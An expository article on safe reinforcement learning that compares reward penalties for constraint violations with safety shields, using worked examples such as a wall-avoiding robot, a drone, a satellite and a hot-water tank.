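# Constraint penalties and safety shields in reinforcement learning: does penalising violations during training make a policy safe?

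## What a penalty does and what a shield does

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually by giving each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, so that the agent collects more reward.

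An agent that controls a physical machine can break it or hurt someone while it is still learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the remedies into shaping the reward, adding a second cost function with a limit on it, and blocking unsafe actions as they arise. The first two mostly work by deducting from the agent's reward, so in practice the choice is between penalties and shields, which block actions.

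Consider a wheeled robot that must cross a room to a marked spot without touching a wall. Its state is its position and speed, and its actions are steering and acceleration commands. It earns 10 points on arrival and nothing before that. One attempt, from the starting position until arrival or a time limit, is an episode. Rewards that come later usually count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 10 points after 100 steps are worth about 3.7 at the start, which gives the robot a reason to hurry. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards,

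$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. There are no walls in this formula. If the quickest route scrapes a corner, the optimal policy scrapes it. Each step on which the robot touches a wall is a constraint violation; more generally, a violation is a step or episode in which the system enters a state, or incurs a cost, that the designer has forbidden.

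### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest remedy is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a constant $K$ before training and subtracts it from the reward at every violation:

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) - K \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{violation at step } t].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. The penalty leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and requires no knowledge of how the robot moves, only a sensor that registers contact. But the agent has to hit walls to learn to avoid them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods of this kind can be unsafe during training, especially at the beginning, and that they usually converge to a safer policy but without any formal guarantee. They also list ways the reward can go wrong. The designer may overlook something that the agent then exploits,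 or the finished policy may meet states unlike those it trained on. The agent may also learn to act safely but ignore the task, for example by parking in the middle of the room, where it never incurs the penalty $K$.

A fixed penalty forces the designer to say how many points a touch is worth. It is often easier to say how many touches are tolerable, and the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) states the problem in that form. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the loop described above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, follow the mathematician Eitan Altman's 1999 treatment in adding a cost $c$ and a limit $d$:

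$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

For the robot, $c$ is 1 on a step with contact and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a cost limit of $d = 0.1$ allows an average of one step with contact every ten episodes.

A common way to find a policy that respects the limit is a Lagrangian penalty, which subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward, raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while violations exceed the limit, and can lower it when they do not. When $\lambda$ is fixed, this is an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, which for the robot is the fixed penalty with $K = \lambda$. So a CMDP states the requirement differently, but the method that solves it often still penalises violations through the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues prefer the constrained form because a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning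 and does not guarantee that the constraint holds. They also acknowledge that most of the theory concerns the policy at the end of training, and that keeping every intermediate policy within the limit is much harder.

### Shields

A shield is any mechanism between policy and environment that blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Control engineers call much the same thing a safety filter, a safety layer or run time assurance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the term "shield" into reinforcement learning. In that paper, the shield can act before the agent chooses, by supplying a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if necessary.

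Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by what they do to the action.

- *Masking* happens ahead of the decision. The mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest. If the robot's policy gives 0.5 to driving forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.2 to turning right, and forward is unsafe, the robot chooses left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.
- *Replacement* happens after the decision. The shield passes a safe action through unchanged and swaps an unsafe one for a backup, which may be a fixed manoeuvre such as full braking or a random draw from the safe actions.
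- *Projection* also happens after the decision, but the shield executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, $\arg\min_{\hat a} \text{dist}(a, \hat a)$ over safe $\hat a$. If the robot asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² and anything up to 0.4 is safe, it gets 0.4.

Masking requires a fast way to find a reasonably large set of safe actions in every state; if it finds only one or two, the agent has little to explore. Replacement requires only a check on the proposed action and one backup action. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which a discrete action set may not have, and typically an optimisation at every step. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection concentrates the agent's training experience at the boundary of the safe actions, since every unsafe action is moved there, and that a fixed backup manoeuvre appears more often than the policy would choose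 it.

The designer must also decide what the agent should learn from a step on which the shield overruled it. The reward can be credited to the action the agent proposed or to the action the shield executed. The designer can also subtract a correction penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the shield changes the action, whether or not a violation occurred. Penalties and shields can therefore be combined, and many experiments with shields use both.

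An action can be unsafe even if it causes no violation on the next step, because it can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a robot driving at 2 m/s down a corridor too narrow to turn in, with brakes that slow it at 1 m/s², needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the end wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains the states that are acceptable in themselves, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the constraint satisfied from then on. A safe action is one that leads to a state in the safe set for every outcome that the model's uncertainties allow. At least one such action exists from every state in the safe set, so a system that starts there and executes only safe actions never leaves.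 *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states the same guarantee, with the same condition on the starting state, for a safety filter made of a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening.

A shield needs a model of what actions do, including facts such as the robot's braking distance. The model can be rough. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse abstraction of the environment, as long as it covers everything the real environment can do, and Könighofer and colleagues leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the location of the goal. But if a shield with a rough model must never allow an unsafe action, it will also reject some safe ones, and the robot may stay farther from walls than it needs to. A model that underestimates the danger is worse. If the model assumes a shorter braking distance than the 3 metres needed on a wet floor, the shield lets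 the robot drive into the wall.

A penalty changes which actions the agent prefers, but only through learning. On the first step of training, a robot with $K = 5$ and a robot with $K = 5000$ behave identically because neither has hit anything yet. A shield limits what the agent can do, so it works from that first step, however poor the policy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes safety filters as independent of the control policy because they check the proposed action and modify it if necessary. However, a penalty can discourage harms whose mechanism nobody has modelled, as long as something detects them when they occur.

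In a small demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone had to deliver a package in a grid world while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which their model treated as actively trying to collide. Agents with and without a shield both received a negative reward for each violation. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The test favoured shielding because a grid world is among the easiest environments to model correctly, and because the shield took over the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

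### What "safe" can mean

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up three meanings.

| Meaning | Condition | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | $\Pr[\text{violation at step } t] = 0$ for every $t$ | It never touches a wall |
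| Bounded probability of violation | $\Pr[\text{any violation in the episode}] \le \delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of episodes contain a touch |
| Bounded average cost | $\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost per episode}] \le d$ | At most $d$ touches per episode on average |

Suppose one robot touches the wall for exactly one step in every episode, while another avoids it in 19 episodes out of 20 and scrapes along it for 20 steps in the remaining one. Both average one step of contact per episode, so a CMDP with $d = 1$ accepts both. Yet the probability of a violation in an episode is 100% for the first robot and 5% for the second. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that, for real robots, a requirement such as collision avoidance is naturally a statement about probability and is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative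 cost.

The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier work that used this inequality to replace the probability constraint with a more cautious limit on the expected count. An average of 0.05 touches per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one. This guarantee holds only if the count is undiscounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a touch at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a policy whose touches come late can meet a discounted limit of 0.05 even if far more than 5% of its episodes contain one.

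Probabilities per step can also mislead. A robot with an independent 1% chance of touching the wall on each step has a 63% chance of touching it at least once in 100 steps. A related problem affects shields that work with probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which a risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, a safe alternative is always available, and the risk over four steps must stay within 0.1. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still meet this requirement by playing safe afterwards. Each time the risky action turns out well, the shield permits it again, so an agent that takes it on all four steps runs a total risk of 34%. They knowingly accept this defect because the stricter rules they consider are either hard to compute and conservative or liable to block every action.

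*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks constraints by strength. Hard constraints are the strongest, followed by constraints that hold with a stated probability, and then by methods that only encourage the policy to satisfy constraints. Penalty terms belong to the weakest level, and so do limits on expected total cost, which a CMDP uses. A CMDP is stricter than a penalty in that it sets an explicit limit, but a policy can meet that limit exactly and still produce violations in every episode.

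### What to measure

Four measurements make the cases comparable: violations during training, violations by the finished policy, the steps and time training takes, and performance on the task. Violations during training matter much more on a real machine than in a simulator, where a crash only requires a reset. Steps and time need separate counts because a shield can reduce the number of steps while making each one slower, and because some of its computation may happen outside training. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, computes its shield once, offline, before the agent takes a step. Task performance is included because a robot that stays parked can avoid violations without doing its task.

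Comparisons of safety methods also depend on when violations are measured. The robotics benchmark *safe-control-gym* (2021) tracked the fraction of time in violation as the amount of training data grew. One agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with a safety layer that corrected its actions. Another controller used a safety filter that improved its model from data. After training, the two satisfied the constraints about equally well, but the agent with the safety layer needed far more training examples to reach that level. Testing only the finished controllers would not have shown this difference. PPO alone also reduced its violations, but not to the level of the safety filter.

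Forbidding all risk can also reduce an agent's reward. In a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could push the drone off course, and shields capped the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5%. The zero-risk shield made the drone take the long way round a building, which lowered its final reward. The agents under the 3% and 5% shields learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield.

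A policy trained with a shield can be tested in two ways. Shielded evaluation leaves the shield on and measures the whole system, while unshielded evaluation removes it and measures what the policy itself has learned. The results can be very different. If a robot steers at the wall on every lap and the shield corrects it every time, shielded evaluation records zero violations. Alshiekh and colleagues warned that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even when the agent was punished for each correction, and concluded that the shield must stay active after learning. They also observed that a shield placed behind the agent works on a policy that has stopped learning, so a designer can train with a penalty alone and add the shield at deployment.

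## How large a penalty must be

Suppose the wheeled robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route earns 10 points but runs close to a wall, which the robot touches on one trip in ten. The long route earns 8 points and never comes near a wall. Without a penalty, the robot takes the short route. With a fixed penalty $K$ per touch, the short route earns $10 - 0.1K$ points on average, which is less than 8 only if $K$ exceeds 20.

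That 20 is the shadow price of the constraint, the reward given up per unit of violation avoided. The robot gives up 2 points by going the long way and avoids 0.1 touches per trip, and 2 divided by 0.1 is 20. (In a heated building, the shadow price would be the extra energy spent per unit of discomfort avoided.) More generally, suppose the riskier option earns $\Delta R$ more than the safer one, has a violation probability higher by $\Delta p$, and produces its violation $T$ steps after the reward. The penalty must then satisfy

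$$K > \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta p \,\gamma^{T}}.$$

This formula does not include how bad a touch is. If the robot collects its points first and touches the wall 100 steps later, on its way out, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold to about 55. A delay of 500 steps raises it to about 3,000. The threshold also rises when violations are rare. If the short route has a 0.1% chance of a touch instead of 10%, the threshold is 2,000. It rises too when the long route is only slightly safer. If the long route had a 9% chance of a touch, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

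A designer who knew all these quantities could calculate $K$, but would then have little need for a learning agent to choose the route. In practice, designers find a value by trial and error. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) observe in *CSPO* that without careful tuning of penalty factors, the policy is either overly conservative or keeps violating the constraint.

### When some violations are acceptable

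If the designer tolerates a touch on 5% of trips, the robot can meet this limit by choosing between the routes at random, taking each half the time. It then earns 9 points on average, the most any policy within the limit can earn. But no fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. If the robot takes the short route on a share $q$ of its trips, its penalised reward is $8 + 2q - 0.1Kq$, which is a straight line in $q$.

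| Share of trips on the short route | Probability of a touch | Reward before penalty | With $K=15$ | With $K=20$ | With $K=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

If the penalty is below 20, the best policy always takes the short route and breaks the limit. A penalty above 20 makes it always take the long route, which wastes a point per trip. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two routes is worth 8, so the penalty doesn't favour the right one.

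The same kind of tie can arise in other CMDPs. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in a CMDP every deterministic policy may be worse than some randomised one. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses this fact to show why it isn't enough to find the best multiplier, subtract the cost, weighted by that multiplier, from the reward, and solve the result as an ordinary problem. The solutions include the right policy, but also many others, including deterministic ones that can't be optimal in the CMDP. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only uniformly random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

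In his own example, the best policy also depends on how often episodes start in each state, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process one policy is best from every starting state. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the right it can only stay, which earns a point of reward and a point on a second score, whose average must not be negative. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or cross over, which earns a point of reward but loses a point on the second score. Starts on the right therefore make up for crossings from the left. If 75% of episodes start on the left, the best policy crosses from there with probability 1/3; if 60% do, it crosses with probability 2/3.

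Randomising may also be unwelcome. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability in autonomous driving, where few people would accept a car that chooses its actions at random. But even checking whether there is a deterministic policy that meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to the mixtures themselves, because a mixture can combine infrequent catastrophes with overly cautious behaviour the rest of the time.

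The essay builds on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify exactly what a goal must satisfy for this to be true. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward for each state and action can express the goals in a wide class of problems. That class includes CMDPs, where constraints have a tolerated level of violation.

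A penalty can make the mixed policy the unique optimum if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In optimisation theory, a penalty function is *exact* if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained one. The standard exact penalty is proportional to the excess, here $\beta \max(0,\, 0.1q - 0.05)$. For any weight $\beta$ above 20, which is again the shadow price, the penalised reward rises until $q = 0.5$ and falls afterwards, so the best policy is the 50:50 mixture. A quadratic penalty, $\beta \max(0,\, 0.1q - 0.05)^2$, is smoother and easier to optimise, but it is not exact because it barely penalises a small excess. Its optimum exceeds the limit by $10/\beta$, so with $\beta = 1000$ the robot touches the wall on 6% of trips instead of 5%.

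The excess is a property of the whole policy, so when the robot touches the wall on one trip, that trip alone doesn't show whether the touch was one of the tolerated 5%. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) therefore estimate from each batch of trips how often the current policy visits each state and action, and derive a temporary reward from the estimate. For a quadratic penalty, this amounts to deducting $2\beta$ times the current excess for each violation. In the two-route example with $\beta = 1000$, the deduction is 10 when the robot takes the short route on 55% of its trips, 20 at 60%, and 40 at 70%. A deduction fixed at 20 would give every mixture of the two routes the same expected reward, but this one grows when the robot takes the short route more often and shrinks when it does so less often, which pushes the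 policy back to 60%.

Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy their method produces comes within any chosen tolerance of the best value, and that its expected violation is within the same tolerance. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a smooth convex constraint that at least one policy satisfies, and a class of policies flexible enough to approximate any policy. Their agent's goal is to visit as wide a range of states as possible, so the result does not directly concern task reward. Lagrangian methods also change the penalty during training, but by a different rule.

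### When no violations are acceptable

If the tolerated probability is zero, no mixture is needed and a fixed penalty can work. In the two-route example, any $K$ above 20 makes the long route optimal, and that route is also the best policy that never touches a wall. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds much more generally. For any penalty above a finite threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids violations and earns as much as any policy that avoids them. Raising the penalty further does not make the optimal policy worse.

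The proof compares states inside and outside the safe set. From a state inside it, the best safe policy never incurs the penalty, so what that policy earns doesn't depend on $K$. From a state outside, a violation is inevitable. If it always comes within $T_f$ steps, each extra point of penalty lowers the value of the state by at least $\gamma^{T_f}$. Raise $K$ far enough and even the best state outside becomes worse than the worst state inside, so no optimal policy ever leaves. In discrete time, the sufficient threshold is

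$$K^* = \Big[\, R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \Big]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward per step outside the safe set, so the first term bounds the reward the agent can collect before the violation. $V_{\min}$ is what the best safe policy earns from the worst state inside the safe set. The middle term compares the largest reward for a step that leaves the safe set or starts outside it with the smallest reward for a step that ends inside it.

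The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that the system starts inside the safe set, where it always has an action that keeps it there. It also assumes an upper bound on the time between leaving the safe set and the violation. The basic version treats a violation as the end of the episode, though Massiani and colleagues note that a higher threshold covers the case where the system continues and collects more reward.

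The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ matters most in practice. Massiani and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a shelf and a deliberately perverse reward. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time while driving to the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off, until it hits the ground and breaks. With the settings they plot, a penalty of about 4.4 for hitting the ground is enough if the fall lasts one unit of time, but a fall of five units requires about 295. If the robot were penalised as it crossed the edge instead, a penalty of just under 1 would be enough. They recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, but this requires the designer to know roughly where the safe set ends, as a shield also does.

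The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite must hold its distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. Designers usually prefer a reward that gives more guidance, so Massiani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed. The satellite could earn this reward even when it was moving too fast to be saved, which raised the required penalty to 111. A reward that was instead reduced for high speed and thrust required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states unattractive.

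They expect the theorem to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy avoids failure whatever the disturbance. Where no such policy exists, they suggest limiting risk instead, and for limits above zero they find the same tie as in the two-route example. They conclude that penalties alone are ill suited to tasks in which the designer allows some risk.

### A formula for the smallest sufficient penalty

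Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, start from environments where perfect safety may be out of reach. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible from every starting state. Their "Minmax penalty" is a reward that replaces the usual one whenever the agent enters an unsafe state:

$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

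$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest task rewards. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The controllability $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and $C$ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. The formula therefore divides the reward that a risky policy could gain over the longest expected episode by the smallest reduction in risk that the agent could get in exchange.

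For the two-route robot, count each route as a single step, so that $D = 1$. The chances of a safe ending are 0.9 and 1, so $C = 0.1$. With rewards between 0 and 10, the formula gives $-100$. The actual requirement is much milder: the short route is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1x$ when a touch is worth $x$, and this is below 8 as soon as $x$ is below $-10$. (Subtracting a penalty of 20 from the 10 points gives the same figure.)

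Nangue Tasse and colleagues state a theorem that if the reward in unsafe states is below $\bar R_{\min}$, the optimal policy is safe, and if it is above, the optimal policy is unsafe whatever the task reward. The second claim cannot hold in general. A value of $-15$ already makes the robot take the long route, and if the long route gave more reward, the robot would take it without any penalty. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty large enough for every task reward in the range, and often far larger than a particular task needs.

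The theorem assumes that rewards are undiscounted, that every unsafe state ends the episode, and that $C$ is above zero. If two policies are equally safe, their difference is zero, which makes $C$ zero and breaks the last condition unless the calculation leaves such pairs out, as the paper's worked example does.

Calculating $D$ and $C$ requires knowing the outcome of every policy, so the practical algorithm uses a substitute. It tracks the lowest and highest values that the agent has estimated for any state so far, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for entering an unsafe state. This treats $C$ as 1. In a random environment, the penalty is supposed to grow as the agent keeps entering unsafe states and its estimates fall. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, a follow-up by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), presents the same rule as a way to set a penalty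 without adding settings to tune.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the rule in a grid world where the agent had to get round a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. On a quarter of the steps, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. When they used fixed penalties between 0 and 5, the agent kept falling into the lava with small penalties and took longer to learn with large ones. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made the environment more random.

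They also used a harder version of a standard navigation task, in which any collision ended the episode with a reward of $-1$. They tested trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard learning algorithm, and two methods with a cost limit of zero: TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). All three kept colliding at a high rate. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less, both during training and at the end, but collected less reward. Plain TRPO's failure mainly confirms that a reward of $-1$ was too mild a punishment. The failure of the two constrained methods is more informative, because they could increase the penalty for collisions or restrict the policy directly.

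### Why training may not find the optimal policy

The theorem in *ROSARL* and the results of Massiani and colleagues describe the policy that maximises the penalised reward. Training returns a policy that has done well on a finite number of attempts, and this policy can differ from the maximising one even when $K$ is above its threshold.

If the short route leads to a touch once in 1,000 trips and $K = 2{,}500$, the short route is worth 7.5 on average and the long route 8. But in 1,000 trips on the short route, the robot has a 37% chance of never touching the wall. If it never does, the short route will have earned 10 points every time, and the robot will prefer it however large the penalty is.

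When violations occur, a large penalty makes the data noisy. At $K = 2{,}500$, the penalty per trip has a standard deviation of about 79 points, while the difference the robot needs to detect is half a point. It needs about 100,000 trips to estimate the average to within a quarter of a point. A larger $K$ widens the gap between the routes, but it also raises the noise in proportion. However large the penalty, the robot needs around 4,000 trips before the gap is twice the uncertainty, and about four of those trips will end in a touch. The differences in task reward that the robot should also learn from stay the same size, so the added noise makes them harder to detect. Methods that adjust the policy along an estimated gradient are also affected by this noise, because the gradient is an average over such trips. Massiani and colleagues' theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, but they acknowledge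 that very large penalties can cause poor exploration or badly conditioned numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be best in practice.

The agent may also learn to stay parked, the failure that Krasowski and colleagues warned about. Suppose that early in training the robot touches a wall on half its attempts and reaches the goal on one in 50. With $K = 21$, just above the threshold for the original two routes, an attempt scores $0.2 - 10.5 = -10.3$ points on average, while parking scores 0. Each update makes the robot move less, and a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to discover that the long route earns 8 points. The optimal policy is still the one the designer wanted, but the robot may never find it. A larger penalty makes this worse, because the robot must learn to touch walls even less often before moving scores higher than parking.

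Another source of error is the neural network that estimates values or chooses actions. *Safe Value Functions* relies in its proof on the penalty lowering values outside the safe set and leaving those inside unchanged. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so a value of $-2{,}000$ just outside the safe set can lower its estimates for safe states nearby, and the robot then avoids space it could use. The network can also overestimate the value of a state from which failure is unavoidable, making that state look acceptable. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds for such approximations, and they leave open whether any finite penalty makes the resulting policy safe.

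### Penalties when a violation ends the episode

Many training set-ups end the episode at a violation, as a real crash would. This can strengthen or weaken the penalty, depending on what the agent would have earned by continuing. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points per step, to encourage it to hurry, and is 200 steps from the goal. If it drives there, it loses 20 points and earns 10, for a total of $-10$. If there is a wall beside it and touching the wall ends the episode with a penalty of 5, hitting the wall immediately gives a better total of $-5.1$. Ending the episode also caps the total penalty, because a robot that would have scraped along the wall for 20 steps loses $K$ points once instead of 20 times.

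Ending an episode acts as a penalty if the remaining rewards are positive. The method Constraints as Terminations uses this. At each step it computes a termination probability $\delta$, which grows with the size of the worst current violation, and multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by $1 - \delta$. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues used the method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. They capped $\delta$ at 25% for soft constraints, such as limits on joint torque and foot slippage. Violating a hard constraint, such as by falling over or hitting the ground with anything but a foot, set $\delta$ to 1.

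They found that this method conflicts with ordinary penalties. Robot designers usually subtract something from the reward for power consumption and jerky movement, so that a step earns $r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, $\psi$ the discouraged quantity and $\lambda$ its weight. With terminations, the agent receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi,$$

so a violation shrinks the penalty along with the reward. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for power, a net $-2$. If the same step also breaks a soft torque limit by enough to make $\delta = 0.25$, the agent receives $-1.5$. If it breaks a hard limit, it receives 0. The coincidence is likely, because the movements that use the most power are also the ones that strain the torque and speed limits. The agent gets a discount on the penalty exactly when it violates a constraint.

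Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by making every term of the reward non-negative. Instead of subtracting $\lambda\psi$, they add a bonus proportional to $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a scaling constant. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power and shrinks as it uses more. Multiplying by $1 - \delta$ can then only reduce what the agent receives. In simulation, the trained robot committed no hard violations and spent up to ten times less time violating soft constraints than a robot trained without constraints. They expected some soft violations to remain because, with $\delta$ capped at 25%, the optimal policy still breaks a limit whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss. The deterrent also depends on how much reward the robot can still earn. If the two-route robot touches the wall after it has collected its 10 points and has nothing more to earn, it loses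 no reward when the episode ends.

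## The first direct comparisons: a water tank, a ball and a spaceship

The thresholds for a sufficient penalty apply to optimal policies, so experiments are needed to compare penalised and shielded agents after ordinary training. Alshiekh and colleagues ran some of the earliest such experiments in 2017, and they explain their method using the example of a hot-water tank.

### The water tank as a game

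The tank holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know. The agent opens and closes the valve and has to learn which levels save energy. Under the safety rule, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

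Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", where a step lasts one second. The formula $G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100)$ covers the water level. For closing the valve they write

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

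which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A mirror-image formula covers opening. A known procedure turns such formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the sequence of actions and observations and enters an error state as soon as the sequence breaks the rule.

A second automaton describes only the possible changes in the tank's water level, without their probabilities or anything about energy. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when it is closed.

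The two automata together define a game with 602 states. At each step, a player called the environment picks an observation that the tank model permits, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The controller wins if play never reaches the error state. The environment is an opponent in this game, so the controller has to be ready for any sequence of inflows and outflows that could make the tank overflow.

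The algorithm solves the game by working backwards. It starts with all the states in which nothing has gone wrong, and removes every state from which the environment can force play out of the set whatever the controller does. Because the set is now smaller, the environment may be able to force play out of it from other states too, so the algorithm repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. For example, suppose the level is 97 and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. The tank hasn't overflowed, but with an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow, the level will reach 101 by the time the controller is allowed to close the valve. The algorithm therefore removes that state and any choice that could lead to it.

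The states that remain form the winning region $W$, which is this game's version of the safe set. The shield then lists the actions that keep play inside it:

$$\text{allowed}(g, l) = \{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the state that follows. For the tank, the list reduces to two numbers. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids it when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which up to 3 litres may leave, so when the water gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

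Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given its model and what has been observed so far. For every action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with both in which that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The actual tank may be different. If somebody always draws at least half a litre per second from it, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield still forbids it because the model allows the outflow to be zero. The guarantee no longer holds if something happens that the model rules out, such as a burst pipe. The game counts this as a win for the controller, since a controller can't plan for events outside its model.

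### Crediting an action that the shield has changed

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve. The shield keeps it closed, and the agent earns 2 points for that second. The agent credits them to "closed", the action the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the rejected proposal.

With a punishment, the agent records a negative reward, say $-1$, for proposing "open" at 95 litres, so it learns that the action is unsafe without the tank ever overflowing. Without a punishment, it records 2 points for "open", the same as for the safe proposal, because the shield gives both proposals the same effect. The agent then has no reason to prefer the safe proposal, and an optimal policy may propose many unsafe actions.

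They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and the agent updates its estimates for both that action and the rejected ones. If the list has three actions and all are unsafe, the shield picks another, and the agent makes four updates from one step.

Neither treatment prevents learning from converging, provided that the shield chooses its backup actions by a fixed rule and the agent can observe the shield's state. Under these conditions, the shield and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one. For the tank, the shield's state includes how long the valve has been at its current setting.

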